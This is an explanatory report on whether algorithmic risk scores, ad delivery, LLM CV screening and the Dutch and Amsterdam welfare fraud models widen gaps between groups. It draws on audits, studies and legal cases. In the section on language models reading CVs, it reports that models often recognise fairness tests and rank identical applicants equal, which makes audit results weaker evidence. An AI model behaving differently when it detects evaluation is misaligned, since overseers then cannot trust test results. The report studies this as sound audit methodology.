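| Screeners without the tool (January 2015 to July 2016) | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
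| Screeners with the tool (August 2016 to May 2018) | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 points |
| Score alone, simulated for the second period | 71% | 51% | 20 points |

Relying on the score alone would have produced a gap more than twice as large as the one that remained when people used the score. The cut-off of 15 produces a larger gap than most cut-offs, but the screeners' decisions were more equal than decisions based on the score alone at every cut-off of 10 or higher. Supervisors overrode the default for 21% of the children it covered.

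Cheng and colleagues also watched and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors, who looked at the whole report and adjusted for what they saw as the score's limitations. According to the ACLU's account of the interviews, they sometimes disregarded a high score if they thought it mainly reflected a family's poverty. In the tool's first year, a technical fault caused it to show screeners incorrect scores. The county's review cites a study by De-Arteaga and others, which found that screeners' decisions agreed better with the correct scores than with the faulty ones they saw. This is further evidence that screeners did not follow the tool blindly.

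Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that the simulation is purely theoretical, because the county did not design the tool to work without people. The tool's actual use should be compared with the earlier human procedure, and Cheng and colleagues' own figures show a small improvement over that procedure. But the simulation is useful for judging a different policy. If the county made the default harder to override, or cut staff until nobody had time to question it, its decisions would move closer to those in the bottom row of the table.

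The gap can also narrow without any drop in intervention in Black families. In Cheng and colleagues' data, investigations became more common for both groups, and the gap narrowed because the rate rose more for White children. In the longer period that Rittenhouse and colleagues studied, the rate fell by about 4 points for reports involving Black children and hardly changed for other reports. The two studies use different units, children and reports respectively, but the choice of starting year probably also affects the results.

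The ACLU also pointed out that the model predicts removals, and the county partly determines who is removed by deciding whom to investigate. A removal is therefore not independent proof that the score was right, which is a problem for the studies as well as the tool. As in Colorado, the tool could create a feedback loop through retraining or through a family's record. Rittenhouse and colleagues did not test for such a loop, but they found similar effects when they included only families without a report in the previous 12 months, so repeat reports do not explain their main result. No screening tool can correct what happens before the call. Black people make up 13.5% of the county's population, but more than half of its reports involve a Black child.

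### Judges who follow advice selectively

Judges in Kentucky made a risk tool's effect less equal than its scores, the opposite of what happened in Allegheny. Kentucky's pretrial officers were already rating defendants as low, moderate or high risk before June 2011, when a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring a payment (money bail). Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared these defendants with high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no such recommendation.

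Compared with the high-risk group, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk defendants, from a starting rate of 31%. The method of calculating risk had not changed, but the law required all judges to consider the risk ratings, which they had previously used in about 80% of cases. After accounting for this wider use of the ratings, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

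Albright suggests that a recommendation protects judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the judge can point to the official advice. A recommendation can therefore change decisions even when it contains no new information about the defendant.

Judges did not use this protection equally. Cheng and colleagues summarise a 2019 Kentucky study by Albright, which found that after judges received the recommendations, the racial disparity in their bail decisions was larger than in both their previous decisions and the recommendations themselves. Judges had departed from the advice in ways that left Black defendants with money bail more often.

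Judges in Virginia received risk scores when sentencing people for nonviolent crimes, and the state had told them that the scores were meant to reduce the prison population. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores but departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. The scores did not detectably reduce imprisonment or improve public safety. An earlier version of the paper reports racial disparities in the scores and in how judges used them, with judges more likely to follow advice to be lenient when the defendant was White.

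This did not produce a clear statewide increase in racial disparities, but according to Bacon's Rebellion's *Virginia Judges, 1; Artificial Intelligence, 0*, a blog post about the study, disparities did increase among the judges most likely to use the scores. In simulations for the 2019 version, Stevenson and Doleac found that if judges had always followed the recommendations, racial disparities might have grown slightly. The biggest change would have been more imprisonment of defendants under 23 relative to older ones, because youth raises the risk score, while judges often seem to have treated it as a reason for leniency.

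### What decides the direction

When a recommendation pushes decisions one way, its effect on a group is the share of cases in which the advice differs from what officials would otherwise have done, multiplied by the share of those cases in which they follow it. Suppose that advice to release people without money bail differs from judges' usual decisions in 50% of cases for both White and Black defendants. If judges follow it in 60% of those cases for White defendants and 40% for Black defendants, the use of money bail falls by 30 percentage points for White defendants and 20 for Black defendants. The gap widens by 10 points even though the advice was equally lenient to both groups.

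Among Allegheny's high-scoring reports, the default probably narrowed the gap because screeners had been closing reports about White families more often. A default also tends to make officials follow advice more evenly, because they need a reason each time they depart from it. But it cannot remove a disparity in the score itself, and if officials always followed the score, their decisions would reproduce that disparity. A strong default is therefore most likely to narrow the overall gap when the score's recommendations are more equal than decisions under the old procedure. If they are less equal, the result depends on whether officials correct the score's disparity or add their own biases.

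A predictive policing program chooses only where officers patrol, and the officers decide whom to stop there, so their instructions can matter as much as the program's choice of location. In Jabri's jurisdiction, officers patrolled the selected areas as they normally would, and arrests of Black people in traffic incidents appear to have risen. In the Pittsburgh trial, officers were told to avoid strict enforcement of minor offences, and they made hardly any arrests.

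Before launching a program, an agency can estimate how often it would disagree with staff by running it without showing them its advice, then comparing that advice with their decisions for each group. The agency has to wait until after the launch to learn how often staff follow the advice, and that rate may change. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia's judges appeared to use the scores less over time, and in Allegheny the overall gap in investigations began to widen again. An evaluation that ends after one year can therefore measure an effect that does not last.

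## Audits of systems in use

An audit compares a working system's outputs across groups. Auditors with inside access use the system's records of who received which score. Those without it submit test cases, such as job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and compare the outputs. Neither method requires withholding the system from anyone, so audits can cover systems for which nobody would run a randomised trial.

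An audit usually supports only the first of the three claims, that outputs differ by group, because it does not measure what would have happened without the system. To find out whether the gap is growing, someone has to repeat the audit, and the developer may have changed the program in the meantime.

### A health score that predicted costs

American hospitals and insurers use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex illnesses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used score with full access to its inputs, outputs and the patients' later records. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered whether to enrol others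 above the 55th percentile.

Among patients at the automatic threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

The model did not use race. The difference arose because its developers trained it to predict the next year's medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, possibly because of poorer access to care, less trust in doctors or worse treatment by them. The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, care in the following year cost $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients, so an audit that checked calibration only against costs would have found little wrong.

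Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the outcome they predicted:

| Outcome predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Top 3%'s share of all costs | Top 3%'s share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

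The choice of outcome nearly doubled the Black share while changing the other columns much less. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the original score's automatic threshold. By the paper's calculation, swapping healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill, would have raised that share to 46.5%. The calculation uses illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no one knows in advance, so the 26.7% is a better guide to what a new model could achieve.

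Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores, a difference that could be due to chance. Picking the people with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%. These comparisons show that a better score was possible, but they do not test the second claim, that the original score made care more unequal than doctors' choices would have without any score.

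Unequal spending affected both the model's inputs and its target, because the model predicted next year's costs partly from last year's. The score could also affect later spending. Suppose two equally sick patients cost $10,000 and $8,200 a year, and a programme admits anyone whose predicted cost is above $9,000. If extra appointments add $500 to the first patient's bill, the gap in the next year's records grows from $1,800 to $2,300, although both patients are as sick as before. But if the programme also prevents a $3,000 hospital stay, the first patient's costs fall to $7,500, below the second patient's. Obermeyer and colleagues write that such programmes both increase spending on primary care and prevent emergencies. They did not test for a feedback loop, and any loop at this hospital was probably weak on average, because only 1.3% of the sample joined the programme.

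A formula that sets budgets can affect spending more directly. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (2025) covers the algorithm that sets payments to Medicare Advantage plans, which account for more than $450 billion a year in American health spending. If such a formula is trained on past spending, it pays plans less for members of a group that used to receive too little care, so the plans have less to spend on them. The brief proposes two fairer algorithms.

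After the 2019 audit, the score's developer, Optum, repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Among patients with equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Optum and the researchers then tried predicting a mixture of health and costs, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This test used past records, so it does not show who received extra care afterwards. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Optum called the researchers' conclusion "misleading" because hospitals were meant to combine the score with other information, above all the doctor's expertise. The enrolment figures suggest that this expertise made little difference to the racial gap.

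Other evidence supports this explanation. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* found that Black and White patients differed significantly when a cost model rated them high-risk, but not when a chronic-illness model did. Not every risk score has the problem. Milliman, an actuarial firm, tested two of its own diagnosis-based models for Medicare patients using the same definition of racial bias and found no sign of it.

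A 2024 federal rule now requires health providers to look for decision tools that use race, sex, age or certain other characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile (2024). The rule would apparently cover the score that Obermeyer and colleagues examined, which used age and sex. This requirement would not cover a tool with none of the listed inputs, even if it predicted costs and passed over sicker Black patients in the same way. In June 2026 the health department announced that it would not enforce parts of the rule that a court had struck down, but those parts concerned the definition of sex discrimination, according to LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people.

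### Who sees a job advert

A gap between groups can also open before anyone applies for a job. When someone opens Facebook, the platform runs an auction to choose which adverts to show. An advert's chance of winning depends on the advertiser's bid, the platform's estimate of how likely the person is to respond, and a score for the advert's quality. A job advert can therefore reach mostly one group even if the employer doesn't target that group.

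Adverts can reach some groups more than others even when the platform has not learned a stereotype. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) lists three main causes of skewed delivery: the platform's predictions of interest, competition between advertisers, and real differences in how often groups respond. Predictions of interest probably explain why an earlier audit found that Facebook showed bodybuilding adverts to an audience over 80% male. In another case, adverts for careers in science and technology reached fewer women because other advertisers were willing to pay more for women's attention. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, cites a 2015 study in which women saw fewer adverts for highly paid jobs.

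The campaign group Global Witness posted real job adverts on Facebook and let the platform choose who saw them. Men made up 96% of the people who saw the advert for mechanics and 75% of those who saw the one for pilots. Women made up 95% of those who saw the advert for nursery nurses and 77% of those who saw the one for psychologists. Heavier use of Facebook by men cannot alone explain these differences, because it would have made all four audiences lean towards men. The comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from Facebook's predictions of who would be interested and how much from competition between advertisers for the same users.

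In a 2021 audit, researchers from the University of Southern California found that Facebook's delivery of job adverts was skewed by gender, but saw no evidence of systematic gender bias on LinkedIn (The Intercept, 2021). Such a skew is therefore not inevitable, although the researchers could not explain its cause from outside the company. A Facebook spokesman said the system tries to show people the adverts that will interest them most.

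European equality bodies have accepted such tests as evidence. Dotto reported for CNN that in February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Meta, Facebook's owner, should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm to avoid reinforcing gender stereotypes. The Institute agreed that Global Witness's research established a presumption of indirect discrimination, according to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira. The research used adverts from a job site with gender-neutral pictures and wording, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, a 2026 interview with a lawyer from a Dutch women's rights organisation. France's rights watchdog reached a similar conclusion in October 2025 and gave Meta three months to act, according to HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. Meta rejected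 the ruling, Reuters reported in *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

In the United States, Meta had already agreed in 2022 to correct the delivery of housing adverts, in a settlement with the Department of Justice. Its system raises or lowers an advertiser's bids to bring the audience closer to the mix of people who could have seen the advert. The settlement measures the remaining gap as

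½ × Σ |group's share of eligible audience − group's share of actual audience|,

where both shares count views, and the sum runs over the groups. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, but 60% of an advert's views go to women, the gap is ½ × (10 + 10) = 10 percentage points.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested the system by running adverts in pairs, one with the correction and one without. The researchers switched the correction on by labelling adverts for other things, such as a hair product or a golf course, as housing adverts. All 18 pairs in the race test had a gap above 10 points without the correction and below 10 with it. However, the researchers had to estimate the eligible mix from the average of the corrected adverts, which makes those adverts look closer to the target than they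 may have been. Gender gaps were mostly below 5 points even without the correction.

Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, but it had little effect there. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product advert as housing, 43% to 44% of its views went to Black users. With a job or credit label, the share was 55% to 60%, close to the 60% to 65% without a label. They tested only this advert, which they chose because they expected a strong skew, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary job adverts.

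On average, the correction also cut the number of people an advert reached for the same money by 10% and raised the cost per person reached by 12%. In four of six tests with the hair-product advert, both groups being compared saw less of it. Under the settlement's measure, that does not count as a failure, and delivery would count as perfectly equal even if 100 men each saw an advert once and one woman saw it 100 times. Imana and colleagues reached more people in every group, at a lower cost, by running a separate advert for each group and dividing the budget between them.

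Corpus and Koenecke tried a version of this remedy on a state agency's Google adverts, which promoted support for people starting businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, but between April and November 2024 the adverts consistently went more to users whom Google labelled male. Splitting the budget reduced the skew, but Google could not infer some users' gender and offered no way to target those users directly. The researchers designed their split to include them, which also limited the extra cost.

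These audits span several years, but they used different adverts, countries and measures, so they cannot show whether the skew on any platform has grown. A platform that learns from clicks could create a feedback loop that increases the skew, because women who never see an advert for mechanics cannot click on it. Imana and colleagues ran each advert for only 24 hours, which is too short to test for a loop that builds up over months.

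### Language models that read CVs

Auditors have most clearly repeated the same test across model versions in hiring. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 language models whether to invite applicants to a phone interview. They created four pairs of applicants for each of about 6,000 real American job postings. The two applicants in each pair differed only in name, with one name common among Black Americans and the other among White Americans. The models judged each applicant separately.

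GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, gave the same answer for both applicants in 94% of the 24,024 pairs. It invited only the applicant with the White name in 953 pairs and only the applicant with the Black name in 443, so the gap in invitations was (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names. A field experiment with 108 large American companies had found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction.

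None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, by 0.6 to 3.0 points, and the other six had smaller gaps that could be due to chance once the researchers allowed for the number of models they tested. OpenAI's models went from 2.1 points in favour of White names in 2023 to 0.6 in favour of Black names in 2024 and almost no gap (0.1) in 2026. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while most newer models favoured women, one of them by 5.8.

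Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected the bias in the original data and then moved towards neutrality. Their results fit that account but do not test it. Only one model dates from 2023. The two later OpenAI models are small "mini" versions, so size may explain part of the change. Among Meta's models, the smaller favoured Black names by 3.0 points and the larger by only 0.2. Comparing successive versions is also a poor test for a feedback loop, because developers changed much besides the data. If a loop was strengthening the original bias, those other changes outweighed it.

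Other audits disagree about which group models favour. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) lists earlier studies in which models judged one application at a time. Some found that models favoured women and minorities, while others found that they penalised minority applicants. A study of requests for charitable aid found both effects in the same models, which favoured minority applicants when rating them one by one but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five current models to test whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage.

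None of the audit's 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the models rated applicants with Black names 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, about half the advantage in the charity study. Extra tests for hiring ruled out a ranking penalty as large as the one in the charity study, but the audit was not precise enough to rule out a penalty that large in lending or triage.

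These findings conflict with Gao and colleagues' less than they appear to. The two audits had one model in common, Qwen3.5-397B, which favoured Black names by 1.0 point in Gao and colleagues' test. If it had the same gap in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit and the other four models there had none, the average over the five would be 0.2 points, too small for that audit to detect.

The form of the question can also change the apparent size of a bias. When GPT-3.5-turbo gave the two applicants in a pair different answers, it favoured the White name 68% of the time. If a system must choose between equally good applicants, a weak preference could decide many more cases than the 2-point gap suggests. This may be one reason why Wilson and colleagues, in their experiment where people followed biased hiring advice, could treat a preference for White candidates in about three-quarters of cases as realistic.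 Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, so their results do not apply to systems that force a strict order.

Their audit also found that models often detect that they are being tested. When four applications were identical except for names that signalled different races, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked the purpose of the request, they usually called it a test of fairness or bias. But they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties do not prove a hidden racial preference. When the researchers mixed the names among applications of different quality, the models described only 2% of the requests as fairness tests without prompting. A clean result from a side-by-side test with identical CVs can therefore be weak evidence of how a model would rank real applicants.

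Mistakes in an audit's design can also bias its results. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's extra tests, a change of wording seemed to lower the ratings of applicants with Black names by 0.32 points. But those names had appeared on weaker applications, and comparing the same applications reduced the difference to 0.01. The first of four applicants listed also gained about a tenth of a place because of the order, at least as much as any group gained.

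### Many employers, one model

An audit of one employer can miss what happens to people who apply to several. If two employers each reject 40% of applicants and decide independently, 16% of people who apply to both are rejected twice. If the employers use the same model and threshold, 40% are rejected twice, although neither employer has become stricter. When many decision-makers use the same or similar algorithms, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture.

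In theory, employers can also lose from sharing an algorithm. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan's finding that companies sharing an algorithm may hire weaker applicants than if each used a less accurate method of its own. Companies with a shared ranking all pursue the same top candidates. The paper also describes a model in which sharing an algorithm improves the average result for applicants, so the harm may fall on a minority whom every company rejects.

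*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as trust and willingness to take risks. For each job, a model compared their play with that of the employer's current staff to determine which applicants to recommend. The records cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people between December 2018 and December 2022.

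Across all jobs, the models recommended 58.3% of White and 52.5% of Black applicants. The second figure is 90% of the first, and American regulators normally look for discrimination only when the ratio is below 80% and the difference is statistically significant. An earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers had combined jobs in this way and found no problem. But gaps in different jobs can cancel out. If the models recommend 70% of White and 40% of Black applicants for one job and the reverse for another, both combined rates are 55% when the two jobs attract the same number of White applicants and the same number of Black applicants.

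When Bommasani and colleagues examined each job separately, 10.6% of jobs failed the test for Black applicants, and these jobs received 25.9% of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of jobs failed, accounting for 14.7% of their applications. The games contained no names or other obvious signs of race, and pymetrics said it tried to remove bias from every model. Only about 40% of applicants had stated their race, and the researchers could not test jobs with too few such applicants, so they think they have underestimated the problem.

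The records also show how individuals fared across employers. Of the people who applied to four jobs, 10% received no recommendation, and of those who applied to ten, 4% received none. On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications. If each decision were independent and carried that chance of rejection, only about 3% of people would be rejected for all four jobs and 0.02% for all ten. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline that accounted for each job's rejection rate, and it also predicted figures well below the actual ones.

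Some of this clustering comes from shared models and shared game results. Forty-two models screened applicants for more than one company, though few people applied to two companies with the same model. More often, different models scored the same game results, because pymetrics reused them for 330 days. One bad session could therefore count against an applicant many times.

Rejections would also cluster if some people were less suited to most of the jobs, and the researchers had no independent measure of suitability. They compared their results with the field experiment at 108 companies, where repeated rejections were almost exactly as common as they would be if employers decided independently. But that experiment used invented applicants with deliberately similar qualifications. Real applicants differ much more, so some would be rejected repeatedly even if every employer used its own method.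 The comparison therefore does not show how much of the clustering came from using a single vendor.

Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 models, and every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. The difficulty was finding the jobs for which they were recommended. In a simulation where people applied to jobs related to their earlier choices, they needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected from every job to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. Even a recommendation meant only that a recruiter would probably look at the application.

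The study covers one vendor with an unusual method, and no comparable study shows how often lenders that share a model refuse the same people. The selective labels problem suggests that such refusals could be harder to correct than those of a single lender. With separate models, someone refused by one lender may get a loan from another and build a repayment record that the first can later see. If all lenders use the same model, they all refuse that person, and the evidence that the model was wrong never appears. Similarly, a person whom every employer rejects cannot show any of them how well they would have done the job. Repeated rejection may also discourage people from applying, but Bommasani and colleagues did not measure this effect.

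## Public inquiries and lawsuits

Inquiries and lawsuits can reveal why an organisation built a system the way it did and what happened to the people it flagged. Audits compare a system's outputs and seldom reveal these things, but investigators can demand internal documents and question staff. In July 2017, for example, the Dutch tax office told the country's data protection authority that it did not use nationality to select benefit applicants for extra checks. Investigators visited the office in April 2019 and obtained the scoring tables of its risk model, which did use nationality. The director of the benefits department admitted that the earlier statement had been wrong or incomplete.

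Public inquiries and lawsuits tend to follow failures and leave out programs that narrowed a gap between groups, so they cannot be used to estimate how often systems do harm. Important records may also be missing. The Dutch investigators could not reconstruct some searches by nationality because an employee had deleted the results, and nobody had documented how the model was trained before March 2016.

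### Nationality in the childcare benefits model

The Dutch state helps about 583,000 households pay for childcare. It pays in advance, often before checking the application, and later reclaims money that parents were not entitled to. A 2020 report by the data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, describes the model that the benefits department had used since 2013 to decide which applications to check first.

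The model was trained on past applications that staff had labelled correct or incorrect. It used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare centre, and produced a scorecard that gave points for each. Every month, the department used the scorecard to give each application a risk score between 0 and 1. By one account in the report, staff then checked the 100 applications with the highest scores; by another, they checked nearly everything above 0.8, plus the next highest. Payment could be delayed during a check, and staff usually asked the parents for documents. The person checking could see the applicant's nationality but not why the model had picked the application.

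One indicator recorded whether the applicant was Dutch. Not being Dutch raised the score, but not enough to make it high by itself. People with both Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, a junior minister's written answers to parliament in late 2020, gives two reasons for including the indicator. A criminal group had brought people from Bulgaria to register in the Netherlands and claimed benefits in their names, and foreign students had made mistakes in applications for rent benefit.

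The authority concluded that the indicator was discriminatory. A foreign applicant's right to childcare benefit depends partly on living in the Netherlands lawfully, but the model had no indicator for this. It used nationality alone, which treated all foreigners as a higher risk, and the department could have used less intrusive information. The authority therefore found no objective justification for the difference in treatment.

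It also found that the department had unlawfully kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reported that more than 1.4 million people were still registered in this way in May 2018. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) fined the finance minister €2.75 million. DutchNews' *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022) reported a further fine of €3.7 million that year for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

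### What the model did and what officials did

The Dutch tax office wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, and most of them were migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Some had to repay thousands of euros. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes families who fell into debt or lost their homes, and couples who divorced under the stress. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

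The model probably selected only a minority of these parents. If staff checked 100 applications a month, they checked 7,200 in six years, and some of those applications must have contained real errors. Staff would have checked more if the department reviewed every application scoring above 0.8.

Many of the harshest decisions came from a different process. In 2013 the tax office set up a team to find organised fraud, and the team mostly investigated childcare agencies. In some of its cases, officials stopped parents' payments before investigating the parents. A government advisory committee found institutional bias in the treatment of these parents and concluded that the department had deliberately overstepped the limits of enforcement. In 2017 the national ombudsman had already called the department's approach disproportionately harsh. By contrast, Ministerie van Financiën stated that checks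 prompted by the model did not begin with stopping a benefit. That statement comes from the ministry responsible, but it fits the procedure the authority described.

Officials also discriminated without any machine learning. After a report about possible tax irregularities among 120 to 150 people, an employee requested data on every Ghanaian national who had applied for childcare benefit since the start of 2013. Staff prepared and analysed the resulting spreadsheet by hand. The ministry could not explain why the search had included all Ghanaians, and said it should never have happened.

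Under the law, payments were made first and checked later, which made large repayment demands possible. The authority's report calls this payment order a political choice. According to the department's director, the model was meant to prevent such demands by catching mistakes early. Removing the model would therefore have ended one form of discrimination, but not the searches by nationality or the practice of stopping payments first.

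### Whether past findings fed later selection

Amnesty International describes the model as a "discriminatory loop" that learned from experience and flagged foreigners more often. Ministerie van Financiën's *Gegevensbeschermingseffectbeoordeling GEB* (2021), an assessment of the model's privacy risks, confirms part of this account. It states that the results of earlier checks became new training cases. The model helped determine whom staff checked, so it also helped determine its own later training data. Investigators obtained eight scorecards dated from March 2016 to April 2019, a period long enough for several rounds of checks and retraining.

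Whether such a loop widens a gap depends on what the training data includes. Suppose staff check 200 applications from foreigners and 100 from Dutch people, and 10% in each group are wrong. A program that counts only errors counts 20 for foreigners and 10 for Dutch people, so it rates foreigners as riskier, as in the urn model of policing. A program that also learns from the correct applications calculates an error rate of 10% for both groups. The Dutch model learned from both correct and incorrect applications, which makes runaway feedback less likely.

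However, the training data had other weaknesses. A fraud team supplied a list that contained only wrong cases. If this list added 20 foreigners to the example, their apparent error rate would rise to 40 out of 220, or 18%. The ministry said there were relatively few such cases. Staff had also collected many early cases by hand from May 2013, without always recording their source. These made up a substantial part of the training data, so any bias in how staff chose them could have persisted. The labels could also be biased, because the people checking applications could see nationality.

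The ministry reported that the extra weight the model gave to not being Dutch fell over the years. By mid-2018 this indicator no longer improved predictions of incorrect childcare applications, and the department removed it that October. This is evidence against a feedback loop that kept strengthening the indicator. It does not rule out a growing gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, because other indicators, such as income or the number of house moves, may have carried some of the same information.

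The published findings show that the model discriminated and could learn from its own selections, but not that the discrimination grew as a result. Running all eight scorecards on the same applications would show whether later versions selected more foreigners. To find out whether feedback caused any change, researchers would also have to retrain the model without the cases it had selected.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

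Amsterdam began designing a welfare model called Smart Check in 2019, partly to avoid repeating such scandals. It would replace the caseworkers who decided which welfare applications to send to investigators. The city hoped to carry out fewer investigations and find more real problems. The model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not nationality, gender or age. It learned from about 3,400 past investigations.

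The city consulted experts and a council that represented benefit recipients. The council persuaded the city to drop some variables but still opposed the project. It argued that using an algorithm on every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The city then tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and staff reviewed the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the following results for the first version:

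| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows look worse for non-Dutch applicants, and the last looks worse for Dutch ones. The figures imply that reviewers considered 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applications worth investigating, so the fairness measures conflicted as they did for COMPAS. The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly. It also admitted that the model's labels were partly subjective.

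To correct the gap, the developers changed how much each training case counted. Cases that deserved investigation counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more if they had a Western one. The developers did the reverse for cases that did not deserve investigation. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion, and Western and non-Western applicants then had almost equal shares of wrongful flags. However, the gap in the last row grew, as did the difference between full-time parents and other applicants.

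In 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than the city wanted and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The bias also changed direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

Feedback is an unlikely explanation, because the pilot lasted only a few months and there is no sign that the city retrained the model on its results. More than half of the cases in the training data were labelled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. This difference could explain why the model flagged too many people, but not why the bias reversed. Some of the reversal may have been due to chance. If 800 men and 800 women had applied, and the model had wrongly flagged 18% of the men and 22% of the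 women, the margin of error on the 4-point difference would be almost 4 points.

The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it hard to justify piloting an algorithm with so much bias. Staff had wanted perhaps another year of testing. The city went back to its caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they too wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, Pulitzer Center reported. Stopping the pilot therefore prevented harm from the model but left the existing disparity in place. According to the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, however, the pilot gave positive results on the chosen measures and ended because of political concerns.

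Amsterdam's experience is better evidence about the limits of testing than about feedback. A correction that worked on past applications did not work on new ones, and the city learned this only because it kept measuring after the launch. The benefits department's model, by contrast, had used nationality for about five years before the department removed that variable. The department attributed the removal to a loss of predictive value rather than to a test for discrimination.

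### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American lawsuit about hiring software concerns who is responsible when one company's program screens applicants for many employers. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* describes the plaintiff, Derek Mobley, as a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression. He applied for jobs at companies that used Workday's software, and alleges that it screened out applicants because of race, age and disability. His disparate impact claim does not require proof that Workday intended to discriminate.

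Mobley argues that Workday acted as an agent of the employers that rejected him, since they had handed part of their hiring to its software. The court allowed this theory to proceed, partly to avoid a gap in which nobody would be liable, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for job discrimination, supported Mobley's argument. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported that President Trump ordered the agency in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact in its own enforcement, but the private lawsuit continued.

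In May 2025 the court let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over so they could join his age claim. The judge treated Workday's sorting and ranking of applicants as a single policy that affected them all, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). Workday objected that the group would contain millions of dissimilar people who had applied to countless employers (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). This objection also matters for the statistics because combining many jobs can hide gaps that point in opposite directions, as in the pymetrics records.

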